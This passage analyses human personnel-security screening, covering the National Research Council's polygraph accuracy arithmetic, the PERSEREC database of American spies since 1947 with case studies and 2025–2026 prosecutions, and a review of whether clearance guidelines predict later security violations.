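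The polygraph can at best detect lies about the past, so an employer who uses it to screen job applicants must also infer how they will behave in the future. The Council found no plausible theory linking, for example, past drug use to later disclosure of secrets. It suggested comparing the polygraph scores of people who were hired with their later security violations, but knew of no study that had done so.

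### The accuracy index

Researchers often report the percentage of people a test classifies correctly. The Council rejected this measure, partly because it depends on the base rate. Examiners can also raise this percentage by calling difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out. In nine data sets from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of cases without a verdict ranged from zero to 50 percent.

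The Council used an *accuracy index*, written *A*, which does not depend on the base rate or any one threshold. To calculate it, researchers plot the test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at each possible threshold. The points form a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and *A* is the area under it. Guessing gives an *A* of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. *A* is also the probability that a randomly chosen liar will score higher than a randomly chosen truthful person, if ties count as half.

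The same value of *A* can produce different results depending on the threshold. With an *A* of 0.80, one threshold correctly classifies 72.5 percent of liars and the same share of truthful people. A threshold that requires stronger evidence of lying wrongly flags only 12 percent of truthful people but catches only half the liars. One that requires less evidence catches 88 percent of liars but wrongly flags half of the truthful people. The Council called a threshold that flags few people "friendly" and one that flags many "suspicious".

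In 52 sets of laboratory data, the median *A* was 0.86, well above chance. But all the studies the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy, including these, concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which volunteers with little to lose lied about something they had just done. In field studies, examiners sometimes knew the evidence in the case, and researchers often lacked independent proof of who had lied. The Council concluded that the published figures overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, and that the polygraph was almost certainly even less accurate in screening.

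### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

For its best-known example, the Council assumed an *A* of 0.90, higher than it believed the polygraph could reach in practice. It imagined a laboratory with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and calculated what would happen at different thresholds:

| Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent employees flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
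| 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the suspicious threshold in the first row, the laboratory would investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the friendly threshold in the last row, it would investigate only 41 people, but eight spies would keep their access. The test would classify more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly at the friendly threshold, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 percent correctly. The polygraph fails Meehl and Rosen's condition at all three thresholds.

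The same test would do well among criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, the suspicious threshold would flag 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, for a positive predictive value of 83 percent. An investigator could therefore have good reason to trust the polygraph in criminal cases and still be wrong to rely on it to screen employees.

The Council also calculated how many innocent people a test would flag for each spy it caught if its accuracy were lower. The figures below, from the National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to its report, assume that one employee in 1,000 is a spy:

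| Accuracy index *A* | Threshold catches 80% of spies | Threshold catches 50% | Threshold catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 208 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 452 | 232 | 104 |
| 0.70 | 634 | 411 | 240 |
| 0.60 | 741 | 545 | 370 |

These numbers come from a simple model in which the scores of liars and truthful people follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The Council warned against taking them literally, but expected their orders of magnitude to hold for any realistic model. At 208 false positives per spy caught, catching eight spies would mean 1,664 false positives, slightly more than the 1,598 in the worked example, apparently because the Council rounded the false positive rate to 16 percent in the example.

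A more accurate test flags fewer innocent people, but still many for each spy it catches. If the employer wants to catch 80 percent of spies, raising *A* from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number of innocent people flagged per spy caught from 741 to 208. Testing a group in which spies are ten times as common would cut it proportionally more, from 208 to 21 with the better test. If only one employee in 100,000 were a spy, even the better test would flag more than 20,000 innocent people for each spy it caught. The Council stressed that these limits apply to any screening method of similar accuracy, and it found no alternative that had outperformed the polygraph.

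### Why a better threshold does not solve the problem

Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, because the scores of liars and truthful people overlap. A threshold low enough to catch a calm spy also flags every honest employee who is more nervous than the spy.

An employer could in principle calculate the threshold that does the least total harm. When spies are very rare, nearly all mistakes at a threshold that flags many people are false positives, so one that flags few is better unless a single spy can do enormous damage. The National Research Council described how such a calculation would work and then advised against relying on it. The analyst would need to know how many spies there are, how much harm an average undetected one does, and how much a laboratory loses by sidelining an experienced physicist. The harm done by spies ranges from almost nothing to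 the loss of agents' lives or vital technology. Wrongly rejecting an applicant does less harm than wrongly removing a current employee, because applicants have not yet acquired specialized skills, so a threshold that flags many people is easier to defend at hiring.

Official thresholds may also be applied less consistently than they appear to be. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters rated the polygraph charts of the same 30 people, half of whom had committed a mock crime. With the same cutoff on the rating scale, the interpreters would have flagged anywhere from 27 to 76 percent of the innocent people. The Army's wartime psychiatrists had differed in much the same way.

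The agencies seemed to use friendly thresholds, which flag few people. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations in which 290 people, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. The National Research Council calculated that a program that flagged so few people would catch 48 percent of major violators if *A* were 0.90, but only 25 percent if it were 0.80 and 14 percent if it were 0.70. After Robert Hanssen's arrest, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and less than 1 percent had unresolved results. A program that flags 1 percent would catch 30 percent of violators at best and perhaps as few as 7 percent.

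Officials at several agencies nevertheless told the Council that a person who passed was "cleared" of suspicion. In the worked example, passing at the friendly threshold is only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since 10 in 10,000 employees are spies before the test and about 8 in 10,000 are among those who pass. Passing at the suspicious threshold lowers the figure to about 2.4 in 10,000, but the employer has to flag 1,600 people to use that threshold.

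### What a second test adds

Doctors routinely screen for uncommon diseases with an imperfect test, then give a more accurate one to anyone who tests positive. For example, a mammogram may lead to a biopsy. This is called serial testing, and only people who test positive every time count as positive. If the tests' errors are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false positive rates.

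Suppose the laboratory gives everyone who fails the polygraph at the suspicious threshold a second, independent test of the same quality, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent. Together, the tests would catch 64 percent of spies, or 6.4 of the ten on average, and the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 1,598 to about 256. One test at a stricter threshold would catch only five spies and still flag 340 innocent people. Adding a second test works better than moving the threshold because it provides new information.

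Even so, only about 2.4 percent of the people who fail both tests would be spies. A person would have to fail five independent tests in a row to be more likely than not a spy. Requiring all five failures would catch only about a third of the laboratory's spies, because each test misses some of them.

The laboratory could instead use parallel testing, flagging anyone who fails either of two tests. The chance of missing a spy is then the product of the two tests' miss rates, so the pair would catch 96 percent of spies, but the laboratory would also flag more than 2,900 innocent people. Parallel testing is useful for ruling out a condition, while serial testing is useful for confirming it.

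All these figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. The chance that two tests both flag an honest person is the first test's false positive rate multiplied by the second test's false positive rate among honest people the first has already flagged. An employee who failed one polygraph because false accusations frighten her may have much more than a 16 percent chance of failing another. If half of the 1,598 innocent people who fail the first test have a lasting tendency like this and would fail every time, the second test would leave about 930 of them under suspicion instead of 256. If all of them had it, the second test would clear none of them.

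A spy's results on repeated tests can also be dependent. The Council considered what would have happened if Hanssen had taken the FBI's polygraph three times during 15 years of spying, and judged that he would probably have done considerable damage before a test detected him. If each test had a 13 percent chance of catching him, the figure for an *A* of 0.80, three independent tests would have had about a one-in-three chance of catching him. That is probably too high, because whatever helped him pass one test would probably have helped him pass the others. The Council also warned that people can learn to influence their results, and that serious spies have the strongest reasons and the best resources to do so.

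Investigators at the laboratories could look into everyone who failed the polygraph, but the National Research Council found no suitable follow-up test of known accuracy, comparable to a biopsy in medicine. It also found no serious research on the best order for combining the polygraph with other checks. At the Department of Energy, further investigation almost always cleared employees who had not confessed to something. This could mean that nearly all of them were innocent, as one would expect when guilt is rare, or that investigators could not recognize the few who were guilty.

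### The defense of polygraph screening

Supporters of the polygraph argued that it deterred people as well as that it was accurate. The Council heard that the Soviet handlers of John Walker, the Navy spy, had told him to take no post that required a polygraph test and to retire if he could not avoid one. If the story is true, the polygraph kept Walker out of some positions but did not stop him from spying in others.

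The evidence on admissions is better. The Defense Department reported that people had disclosed significant information during polygraph examinations that earlier interviews and investigations had missed. Security officials at several agencies told the Council that the polygraph revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. Experiments with fake lie detectors make these reports plausible. In one, researchers gave students advance information about how to answer a test and later asked whether they had received any. Thirteen of the 20 students connected to a machine they believed could detect lies admitted it, compared with 1 of the 20 asked without the machine.

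The Council accepted that polygraph testing probably had some value of this kind. But it noted that the fake machine drew admissions without being able to detect lies, so admissions are not evidence that a real one can, and that the benefit would shrink if people stopped believing in the device. The Council found no direct research on whether polygraph tests deter spies. It added that fear of a mistaken result can deter good scientists from joining or staying.

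The threshold problem also limits the polygraph's usefulness as a first filter, a role some defend because the test costs little compared with a full investigation. A first filter should miss very few spies, because nobody looks further at the people who pass. A threshold sensitive enough to do that would send hundreds of innocent employees to investigators for each spy, losing much of the saving. A threshold set to spare the investigators would let most spies through. The CIA had already had trouble with too many flags. At one point it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, some for years.

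The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. It said that if agencies used the test anyway, a failing result should lead only to further investigation and never by itself to a penalty, which was already the Department of Energy's rule. The Council worried most about passing results, because officials who believed that a pass cleared someone might relax other precautions that could still catch a spy. It therefore favored measures that make spying harder to do or easier to detect, whoever the spy is.

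Polygraph screening continued after the report. Congress directed the Department of Energy to revise its program in light of the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options for Congress that included narrowing or expanding the program, funding more research and abolishing polygraph screening. The Defense Department's 2015 manual for nuclear weapons duty still provided for polygraph tests in some posts.

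## Spies who held clearances, 1985 to 2026

The ten spies in the National Research Council's laboratory were hypothetical. Most of the public evidence about real spies comes from PERSEREC, the research center that drafted the adjudicative guidelines. The Defense Department set it up after the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage in 1985. One of them was John Walker, a Navy radioman who had worked with codes and had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger appointed a commission under General Richard Stilwell to find out what was wrong with the department's security. Congress then gave the department's security agency another $25 million for fiscal 1986, with an emphasis on reinvestigating people who already held clearances, according to the Defense Security Service (DSS, 2009).

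The commission had found hardly any research on spies or vetting to guide its work, so it asked for a center to produce some. The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) opened in Monterey, California, the next year. Its charter required it to close in 1990 unless the department chose to keep it. The department made it permanent in 1992 after a favorable review, according to PERSEREC.

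One of the center's first projects was a database of Americans known to have spied, or tried to spy, against their country since the Second World War. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) described 117 people. The number rose to 150 in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017). The researchers relied mainly on newspapers, books and other public sources. They counted people convicted of espionage, as well as those who defected, killed themselves before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

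The database leaves out cases that remain classified and spies whom nobody has caught. It also has no comparison group of cleared employees who stayed loyal, so it can show how many spies were in debt, for example, but not whether debt was more common among them than among their colleagues.

### What the database shows

The 2017 report groups the 209 people by when they began to spy. The motive figures count each person once, under a sole or main motive, and leave out less common motives.

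| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by someone else | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Money as sole or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
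| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |

Of the 200 people whose clearance status is known, 138 (69 percent) held a clearance when they began. Wood and Wiskoff found a similar share, 80 out of 110. The share has fallen since 1990, partly because the database now includes more kinds of offense, such as breaking export controls or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Herbig calls passing controlled defense information to a foreign government classic espionage. Of the 186 people who committed it, 134 (72 percent) held a clearance when they began.

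Many of the others depended on a clearance too. Of the 62 people who had none, 22 worked with an accomplice who either had access or remembered secrets from earlier work, ten relied on their own memory, and two had kept documents from a job they were losing. The government had therefore at some time cleared either the spy or an accomplice in 172 of the 209 entries.

Volunteers outnumber recruits by 120 to 87, and friends or relatives, rather than a foreign service, recruited 30 of the 87. This makes the investigator's job harder, because a check on foreign contacts may turn up a foreign officer who is cultivating an employee, but there is no such contact to find when an employee decides alone to telephone an embassy.

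Money has been the most common motive in every period, though less so recently. When Herbig counted every motive a person had, including minor ones, money made up 41 percent of motives in the first period, 45 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, rose to 22 percent. These trends rest on few people and can shift quickly. In the 2008 report, among spies who had begun since 1990 and had a single motive, 57 percent acted from divided loyalties and 7 percent for money. That 7 percent was one person in a group of about 14. By 2017 the group had grown to 22, with 41 percent acting from divided loyalties and 32 percent for money.

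The number of known cases also depends on the government's willingness to prosecute. It doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s, but Wood and Wiskoff point out that the Carter administration had decided in 1977 to prosecute spies aggressively. Earlier cases might have ended without a public prosecution. Better detection also contributed. Many of the new spies of the 1980s were young servicemen who offered secrets for cash and were caught at the first attempt.

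### Passing first and turning later

Research on spies supports Martin and Mercer's view that most insiders turn after they are hired. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to betray them, and *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) also describes the hidden traitor as rare. The ages in the database fit this account. Half of those who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older, and nobody was under 20.

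Most spies would be cleared people even if vetting were excellent, because people who fail it rarely have secrets to sell. So the fact that 69 percent of spies held clearances does not show that vetting doesn't work. Judging it would require knowing how many of the people it rejected would have spied, which nobody can observe.

The finding implies that even a perfect entry test for hostile plans would prevent few cases. Herbig and Wiskoff therefore recommended putting more effort into reassessing people who already have access.

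But reassessment also has a poor record. At least six Americans in the 2002 database were screened while they were spying and kept their clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff note that the process was not designed to detect espionage in progress. Where the method of detection is known, spies were usually caught through surveillance or a tip.

Many researchers have hoped that personal crises would show when to look. By this account, a problem builds up over months, and then some further event, perhaps one more lawyer's bill in a divorce, pushes the person into acting. In the 2008 report, 57 of the 173 people (33 percent) had gone through a divorce, a death, a new relationship or a similar upheaval in the six to eight months before they began. Herbig later broke such problems down for all 209:

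| Reported circumstance | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Immediate financial crisis as the trigger | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict at work or with another person as the trigger | 16 | 8% |
| Unexplained wealth while spying | 44 | 21% |

These counts are probably too low, because newspapers do not report every spy's marriage or bank balance. But reporters and investigators also search a spy's life for trouble much harder than anyone searches the lives of the spy's colleagues. Without figures for those colleagues, nobody can say how much a crisis raises the risk. Unexplained wealth, in the last row, is a sign that spying may already be under way, so it could help to catch a spy but not to predict one.

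### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames had been at the CIA for more than twenty years when he walked into the Soviet Embassy in April 1985, in debt and in the middle of a divorce. His colleagues knew that he drank heavily. He passed routine polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and between the two he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Of the Americans who began spying in the 1980s, only Ames is known to have made more than a million dollars from it. He therefore showed the signs that the guidelines tell adjudicators to look for, and the people around him could see some of them, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

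Robert Hanssen gave the FBI much less to notice. He joined in 1976 and first sold secrets three years later, so a check at hiring would have had to predict that he would become a spy. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test before his arrest in 2001. His wife learned of his early dealings with the Soviets, but nobody told the FBI.

Unlike most spies, Ana Montes was recruited before she was hired. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student at Johns Hopkins University who already worked for Cuban intelligence, recruited her in 1984. In March 1985 the two women traveled to Cuba for training, flying through Madrid and Prague and changing passports on the way. According to Herbig, the training included practice polygraphs. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), became its top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. Her vetting missed the secret trip and her existing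 allegiance, both of which a background investigation is supposed to find.

Cuba used the same approach with Kendall Myers, whom its officers recruited in the late 1970s and told to look for a job with access to secrets. He obtained a Top Secret clearance at the State Department and spied for about three decades with his wife's help. China was less successful with Glenn Shriver, a young American whom its agents paid $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA. He failed the Foreign Service examination twice. In 2010, after his CIA interviews, the authorities arrested him for lying about his foreign contacts. Herbig thinks it likely that the agency had detected his deception well before then. His case shows that vetting can stop an infiltrator. Such successes may be more common than the database suggests, because an agency that turns down a suspicious applicant has no reason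 to announce it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Nathan Laatsch, an information technology specialist, joined the DIA in 2019 and worked in its Insider Threat Division. He had a Top Secret clearance and, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*, access to special access programs, which are more tightly controlled than other classified information. Laatsch offered secrets to a friendly foreign government, but an undercover FBI agent answered in its place. The FBI began its operation in March 2025 after a tip, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, in *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* that his motive was anger at the Trump administration. Agents arrested him on May 29,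 2025, after he left material at an agreed spot, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026, as Cullum (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

Like many people in the database, Laatsch was a disgruntled volunteer with a clearance whom the FBI caught through a tip. His case also suggests that knowing how an agency looks for insiders does not always deter people.

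David Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, had a Top Secret clearance and a civilian job at US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces. In early 2022 he passed secrets about the war in Ukraine to someone he had met through a foreign dating site, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations report *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*. In a similar case, Benjamin Bishop, another retired lieutenant colonel, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student in 2011 and gave her defense secrets. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he reported her but changed her name to a man's. Ongoing checks that rely on self-reporting work badly once the employee has something to hide.

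Two more people pleaded guilty in November 2026. Abraham Lemma, a former technology contractor at the State and Justice Departments and at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, admitted conspiring to spy for Ethiopia (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia*, 2026). Jian Zhao, an Army sergeant, admitted his part in a plot to sell military secrets to China (Seck, *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*, 2026). These four cases are not a full count for the two years, so they cannot be used to update the espionage rate.

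### How rare espionage is

From 1947 to 2015, 138 people in the database are known to have begun spying while they held a clearance, an average of two a year. The number of clearance holders has varied, but four million is a reasonable round figure for recent decades. That gives a rough base rate of one new known spy a year for every two million cleared people, or about one in 100,000 over a 20-year career. The annual rate was about one in 800,000 in the 1980s and has been about one in 2.8 million since 1990.

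A 2009 paper for the Director of National Intelligence puts the figure much higher, at up to 50 espionage convictions a year. At that rate, convictions would match the database's total in little more than four years. The database's count of about three people a year, with or without clearances, is better supported. Its researchers list the offenders by name, and they are unlikely to have missed dozens of convictions a year over three decades of searching. The larger figure may include foreigners or related crimes such as the theft of trade secrets. Even if 50 clearance holders were convicted each year, that would be only one in 80,000 of them.

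Undetected spies are a bigger uncertainty. The count for past years keeps growing as old cases come to light. Wood and Wiskoff knew of 48 people who had begun spying since 1980, but the 2017 report lists 74 for the 1980s alone. Some of the increase may come from broader rules for inclusion, though 95 percent of the 74 committed classic espionage. The counts for recent years will presumably grow too, so the apparent fall since 1990 is partly due to cases not yet discovered. Nobody knows how many spies will never be found. If there were nine undetected spies for every known one, the rate would be one in 200,000 a year.

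A screen given to the whole workforce is meant to find everyone who is spying at the time, not just those who began that year. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the number of known active spies peaked at 35 in 1985. If all of them had held clearances, they would have been about one in 114,000 of the roughly four million people with clearances. The National Research Council's example assumed one spy in 1,000 people, which would mean 4,000 spies in a workforce that size, more than 100 times the known peak. At the rate of known spies, a polygraph program would flag far more innocent people for each spy it caught than in the council's example.

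The same arithmetic applies to personal crises. Suppose that one clearance holder in ten is going through a serious upheaval at any given time, a figure invented for the example. Given the 33 percent found among spies, people in crisis would be more than four times as likely as others to begin spying. But at the known rate of espionage, these 400,000 people would produce less than one new spy a year. Four-fifths of known spies had shown at least one of the problems listed in the adjudicative guidelines, but Herbig and Wiskoff similarly concluded that such problems are too common among cleared people, and spying too rare, for them to predict espionage by themselves.

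## Do clearance criteria predict later violations? 1986 to 2024

Debt, drinking and the other problems in the adjudicative guidelines are too common to identify a spy. They might still predict lesser failures, such as mishandled documents or discharge for misconduct, which happen often enough to study. PERSEREC began to look for evidence that they do. Wiskoff described its first results to a meeting of psychologists in *Personnel Security and Reliability* (1987).

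### Recruits with a record

PERSEREC started with prescreening, or screening out risky people before the government pays for a background investigation. It concentrated on enlisted recruits, mainly because good data on them existed. About one recruit in six had entered with a *moral waiver*, which lets someone join despite an arrest record, drug use or similar trouble. If past misconduct predicts later unreliability, waiver holders in sensitive jobs should do worse than their colleagues.

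The researchers examined four years of service records for the 98,389 recruits of 1980 to 1982 who had undergone a background investigation at some point. Of these, 9,173 had waivers. Investigators found potentially damaging information, which PERSEREC calls an "issue case", on 16.9 percent of the waiver holders and 8.5 percent of the others. In the Army, 7.6 percent of waiver holders were refused a clearance or later lost it, compared with 4.6 percent of the others. But waiver holders were no more likely to be discharged for unsuitability, and they left the service within four years at about the same rate as the others.

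The difference in issue cases is almost circular, because a waiver records earlier misconduct and the investigators then found the same misconduct or more of it. The result did not surprise Wiskoff. Waivers did not predict discharge, which is the outcome in the study that comes closest to measuring how people behaved after they joined.

Means (1983) had found that, among recruits in general, those with waivers for one or two minor misdemeanors left the service significantly more often than others. Selection may explain why PERSEREC's result was different. Its waiver holders had all been good enough candidates for someone to order an investigation, and 70 percent of them had aptitude scores in the upper categories, compared with 62 percent of the other recruits. This is range restriction, because the waiver holders with the worst prospects were probably never considered for sensitive jobs.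 The services also granted waivers for different things, so a waiver reflected a service's rules as much as a recruit's character. About half of the Marines in the study had one, compared with 4 percent of the soldiers, because the Marine Corps was stricter about traffic violations.

Even a link between waivers and discharge would have revealed little about espionage. In the 1980s, about one cleared person in 800,000 became a known spy each year. At that rate, a group of 98,389 people would include an average of about 0.5 known spies over four years, even if all of them held clearances.

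### A questionnaire that predicted the investigation

The Armed Services Applicant Profile was a questionnaire that asked applicants about their opinions and their past, including school, jobs, minor misbehavior, hobbies, alcohol and tobacco. More than 130,000 applicants for active duty completed it between December 1984 and February 1985. By June 1986, 3,275 of those who enlisted had been through a background investigation. Crawford and Trent (1987) tested whether these recruits' answers predicted which of them would become issue cases, as about 12 percent did.

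Crawford and Trent used half of the group to find answers that were more common among issue cases, and built a scoring key from 41 items. They then applied the key to the other half, 1,578 people. This second step was essential because a key fits the people whose answers shaped it better than it fits others.

The scoring key still predicted issue cases in the second half of the sample. In the lowest-scoring fifth, 23.6 percent of people were issue cases, compared with 4.4 percent in the highest fifth. Wiskoff calculated that turning away the lowest fifth would have eliminated about 42 percent of issue cases. The services would have avoided about 75 issue cases and lost about 240 recruits with clean investigations. That may be reasonable when applicants are plentiful and the alternative is paying to investigate each one.

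The two questions about tobacco best separated issue cases from other recruits, followed by questions on minor misbehavior, work history and school. Wiskoff inferred that the typical issue case tended to be unreliable in general, at school as well as at work. An empirical key picks up whatever correlates with the criterion, whether or not it is a cause, so the key's value depends on whether the criterion is worth predicting.

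The questionnaire asked mostly about a recruit's past, and the study compared scores with what investigators learned about that past. It therefore shows that scores on a cheap questionnaire can partly predict the findings of an expensive investigation. It does not show that people with low scores later broke security rules, because nobody followed them. Crawford and Trent also compared scores with clearance decisions in the Army and Air Force. People with Top Secret clearances had scored twice as high on average as those refused a clearance, but only 21 people had been refused, and a refusal is only an adjudicator's prediction of failure.

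By 1987 PERSEREC had also designed but not begun a study of the Marines who guard US embassies, after the guards in Moscow had attracted a great deal of publicity. The concern was security breaches, but the first stage would try to predict who would graduate from guard school. About 900 Marines entered the school each year and 30 percent failed to graduate, which would give researchers about 270 failures a year to study. They planned to use tests that the Marine Corps had already validated for choosing recruiters and drill instructors. Later stages would cover personality, stress and conduct on the job.

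### The review for the Director of National Intelligence

The Director of National Intelligence had the government-wide guidelines checked against social science after they had been in force for more than a decade. The consulting firm EASI Consult was the main author of the resulting papers, which became public in February 2016 after a freedom of information request. EASI Consult (2009) covered the four guidelines on loyalty and foreign ties, and EASI Consult (2010) covered finances. There were two more papers, one on risky behavior and one on crime and computer misuse.

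The review sorted evidence into three levels by how directly it concerned security. The most direct level was research on security violations themselves, including case studies of spies. For foreign ties, the middle level included research on dual citizenship and on ways of measuring attachment to a country. The most remote level concerned the underlying psychology, such as personality, stress and how people identify with groups.

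The review found almost no evidence at the most direct level. No study had scored the issues in applicants' investigations and correlated the scores with later security behavior, which is the basic test of predictive validity. The government had been granting and refusing clearances for decades without that test. There were three major studies on finances, including Herbig's 2008 report on the PERSEREC database.

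Some studies of finances also compared caught spies with similar people who had not spied. These comparisons have the control group that the database lacks, and can suggest how much more common debt is among spies. But they leave out spies who were never caught, and those spies may have managed their money better.

With so little direct evidence, the reviewers relied mostly on studies of conduct that resembles a security violation. To qualify, the conduct had to occur in an organization, break its norms, be intentional, and help or harm someone. The paper on foreign ties drew on research into workplace aggression, police corruption, white-collar crime, academic cheating and traffic violations. The reviewers did not require a betrayal of trust, because too few other jobs carry a comparable public duty.

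Studying employee theft is a sensible way to look for risk factors for espionage, since people who commit the two offenses may well have something in common. It is much less useful for judging how well a guideline identifies individuals, because employee theft is far more common than espionage. The requirement of intent also excludes employees who lose files through carelessness.

The reviewers also used a loose definition of prediction. EASI Consult wrote that "evidence of prediction does not require empirical evidence", and accepted a plausible and theoretically sound argument instead. Sullivan's wartime screening program would have met that standard. The reviewers concluded that evidence supported a guideline if it was consistent with what psychologists know about similar conduct, even if no one had measured the guideline's sensitivity or false positive rate.

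### Problems in 1,084 files

The review also analyzed 1,084 investigation files and found 398 applicants (37 percent) with an important issue and little overlap between guidelines. This is a reason to keep the guidelines separate, because an adjudicator who looked only at debts would miss most of the applicants with other problems. It also makes the adjudicator's work harder, because few applicants stand out by having many problems at once.

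The files describe applicants at the time of their investigations. They cannot show whether the 398 behaved worse afterwards than the other 686.

The 2002 version of the PERSEREC database allows a rough comparison with known spies, about four-fifths of whom had shown at least one of the problems in the guidelines. If 37 percent of all cleared people have such a problem, those who do are about seven times as likely to spy as those who don't. That would make it a strong risk factor, but at the known rate of one spy per 100,000 people over a 20-year career, only about 2 in 100,000 people with such a problem would spy.

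Even the sevenfold difference is probably too large, because known spies' lives get closer scrutiny, and the researchers counted any problem they found, while the file analysis counted only important ones.

### Money and foreign ties

EASI Consult concluded that money problems tend to precede security violations and similar misconduct, and proposed two explanations. Debt can give a person a motive to sell secrets, or the traits that lead people into debt, such as impulsiveness, low conscientiousness and a taste for risk, may also lead them to break security rules.

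If debt supplies the motive, an applicant who has paid it off is no longer a special risk, but if the cause is a lasting trait, paying off the debt changes little. The guidelines allow evidence of recovery to offset a financial problem, and the review looked at how long recovery lasts. Between 19 and 34 percent of people who received bankruptcy counseling got into trouble again, compared with 92 percent of people treated for compulsive gambling. An adjudicator therefore has good reason to be more skeptical of a gambler's recovery than of a bankrupt's, at least when forecasting future money problems. Neither figure measures how many of those who relapsed went on to violate security.

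The findings on foreign ties were more mixed. EASI Consult supported the general approach of looking for conflicts between a person's attachments to the United States and to another country. It judged that attachments are most likely to predict violations when they are part of someone's identity, and reported that people with dual citizenship tend to identify less strongly with the United States. But it also found that people can hold several identities and shift between them as the situation requires, without feeling the conflict that the guidelines assume.

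This finding weakens the case for treating a foreign tie as a warning in itself. Two applicants who both have parents abroad and a second passport might differ greatly in what they would do if a foreign official asked for a favor. EASI Consult advised adjudicators to pay more attention to the strength of an attachment and to how the applicant had dealt with divided loyalties before. At the time, an applicant could offset a foreign tie mainly by showing that it was weak. The reviewers also wanted to give credit to applicants who had strong ties and managed them well.

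They proposed a structured rating scale to help adjudicators combine evidence from different guidelines. They also suggested merging the guidelines on foreign influence and outside activities, which they thought could be done without losing anything. The 2017 directive kept them separate.

The papers on risky behavior and on crime and computer misuse also relied on inference from similar conduct, so their support for the guidelines is also indirect.

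Both papers on money and foreign ties also questioned a basic assumption of the clearance system, that removing risky people leaves reliable ones. Research on ordinary workplaces indicates that good and bad conduct have partly different causes and are not opposite ends of one scale. A lack of debts or arrests gives the adjudicator no reason to refuse an applicant, but it doesn't show that the applicant has good judgment. EASI Consult found almost no research on whether financial history predicts positive security behavior, such as taking care with documents or reporting a colleague's mistake.

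### Guidelines that rest on policy

A guideline can be justified without predicting anything. If an applicant has committed sabotage against the United States, the government can refuse a clearance because of what the person did, without a statistical study of former saboteurs. EASI Consult compared such guidelines to the rules of evidence in American courts, which also rest partly on principle. The same reasoning applies to an employee who fails to report a foreign contact when the rules require it, since that failure is itself a breach of security duties.

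The reviewers judged whether each condition in the guidelines depended on policy, on evidence about behavior, or on both. They did this without input from clearance officials.

| Guideline | Conditions that may count against an applicant | Conditions that need evidence about behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 9 | 9 |
| Foreign influence | 9 | 6 |
| Foreign preference | 10 | 6 |

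Policy alone therefore cannot justify most of these conditions. Only two of the nine financial conditions, fraud or theft and failure to file honest tax returns, also had a policy basis. Living beyond one's means and owning property abroad are both legal. The government counts such things against applicants because it believes they raise the risk of a later violation, and that belief could be wrong. Every condition under the allegiance guideline had a policy basis, but those on sympathy for extremists also needed evidence that sympathizers are more likely to act.

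EASI Consult proposed moving the conditions based purely on policy into a new guideline of "basic qualifications". Adjudicators would refuse on principle any applicant who failed one of them, and could then treat everything else as a question of risk. This would make the government more honest about its reasons for refusing applicants. The government does not know how dangerous relatives abroad are, but an applicant now refused because of one may reasonably suppose that it does.

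### Psychological tests for every applicant

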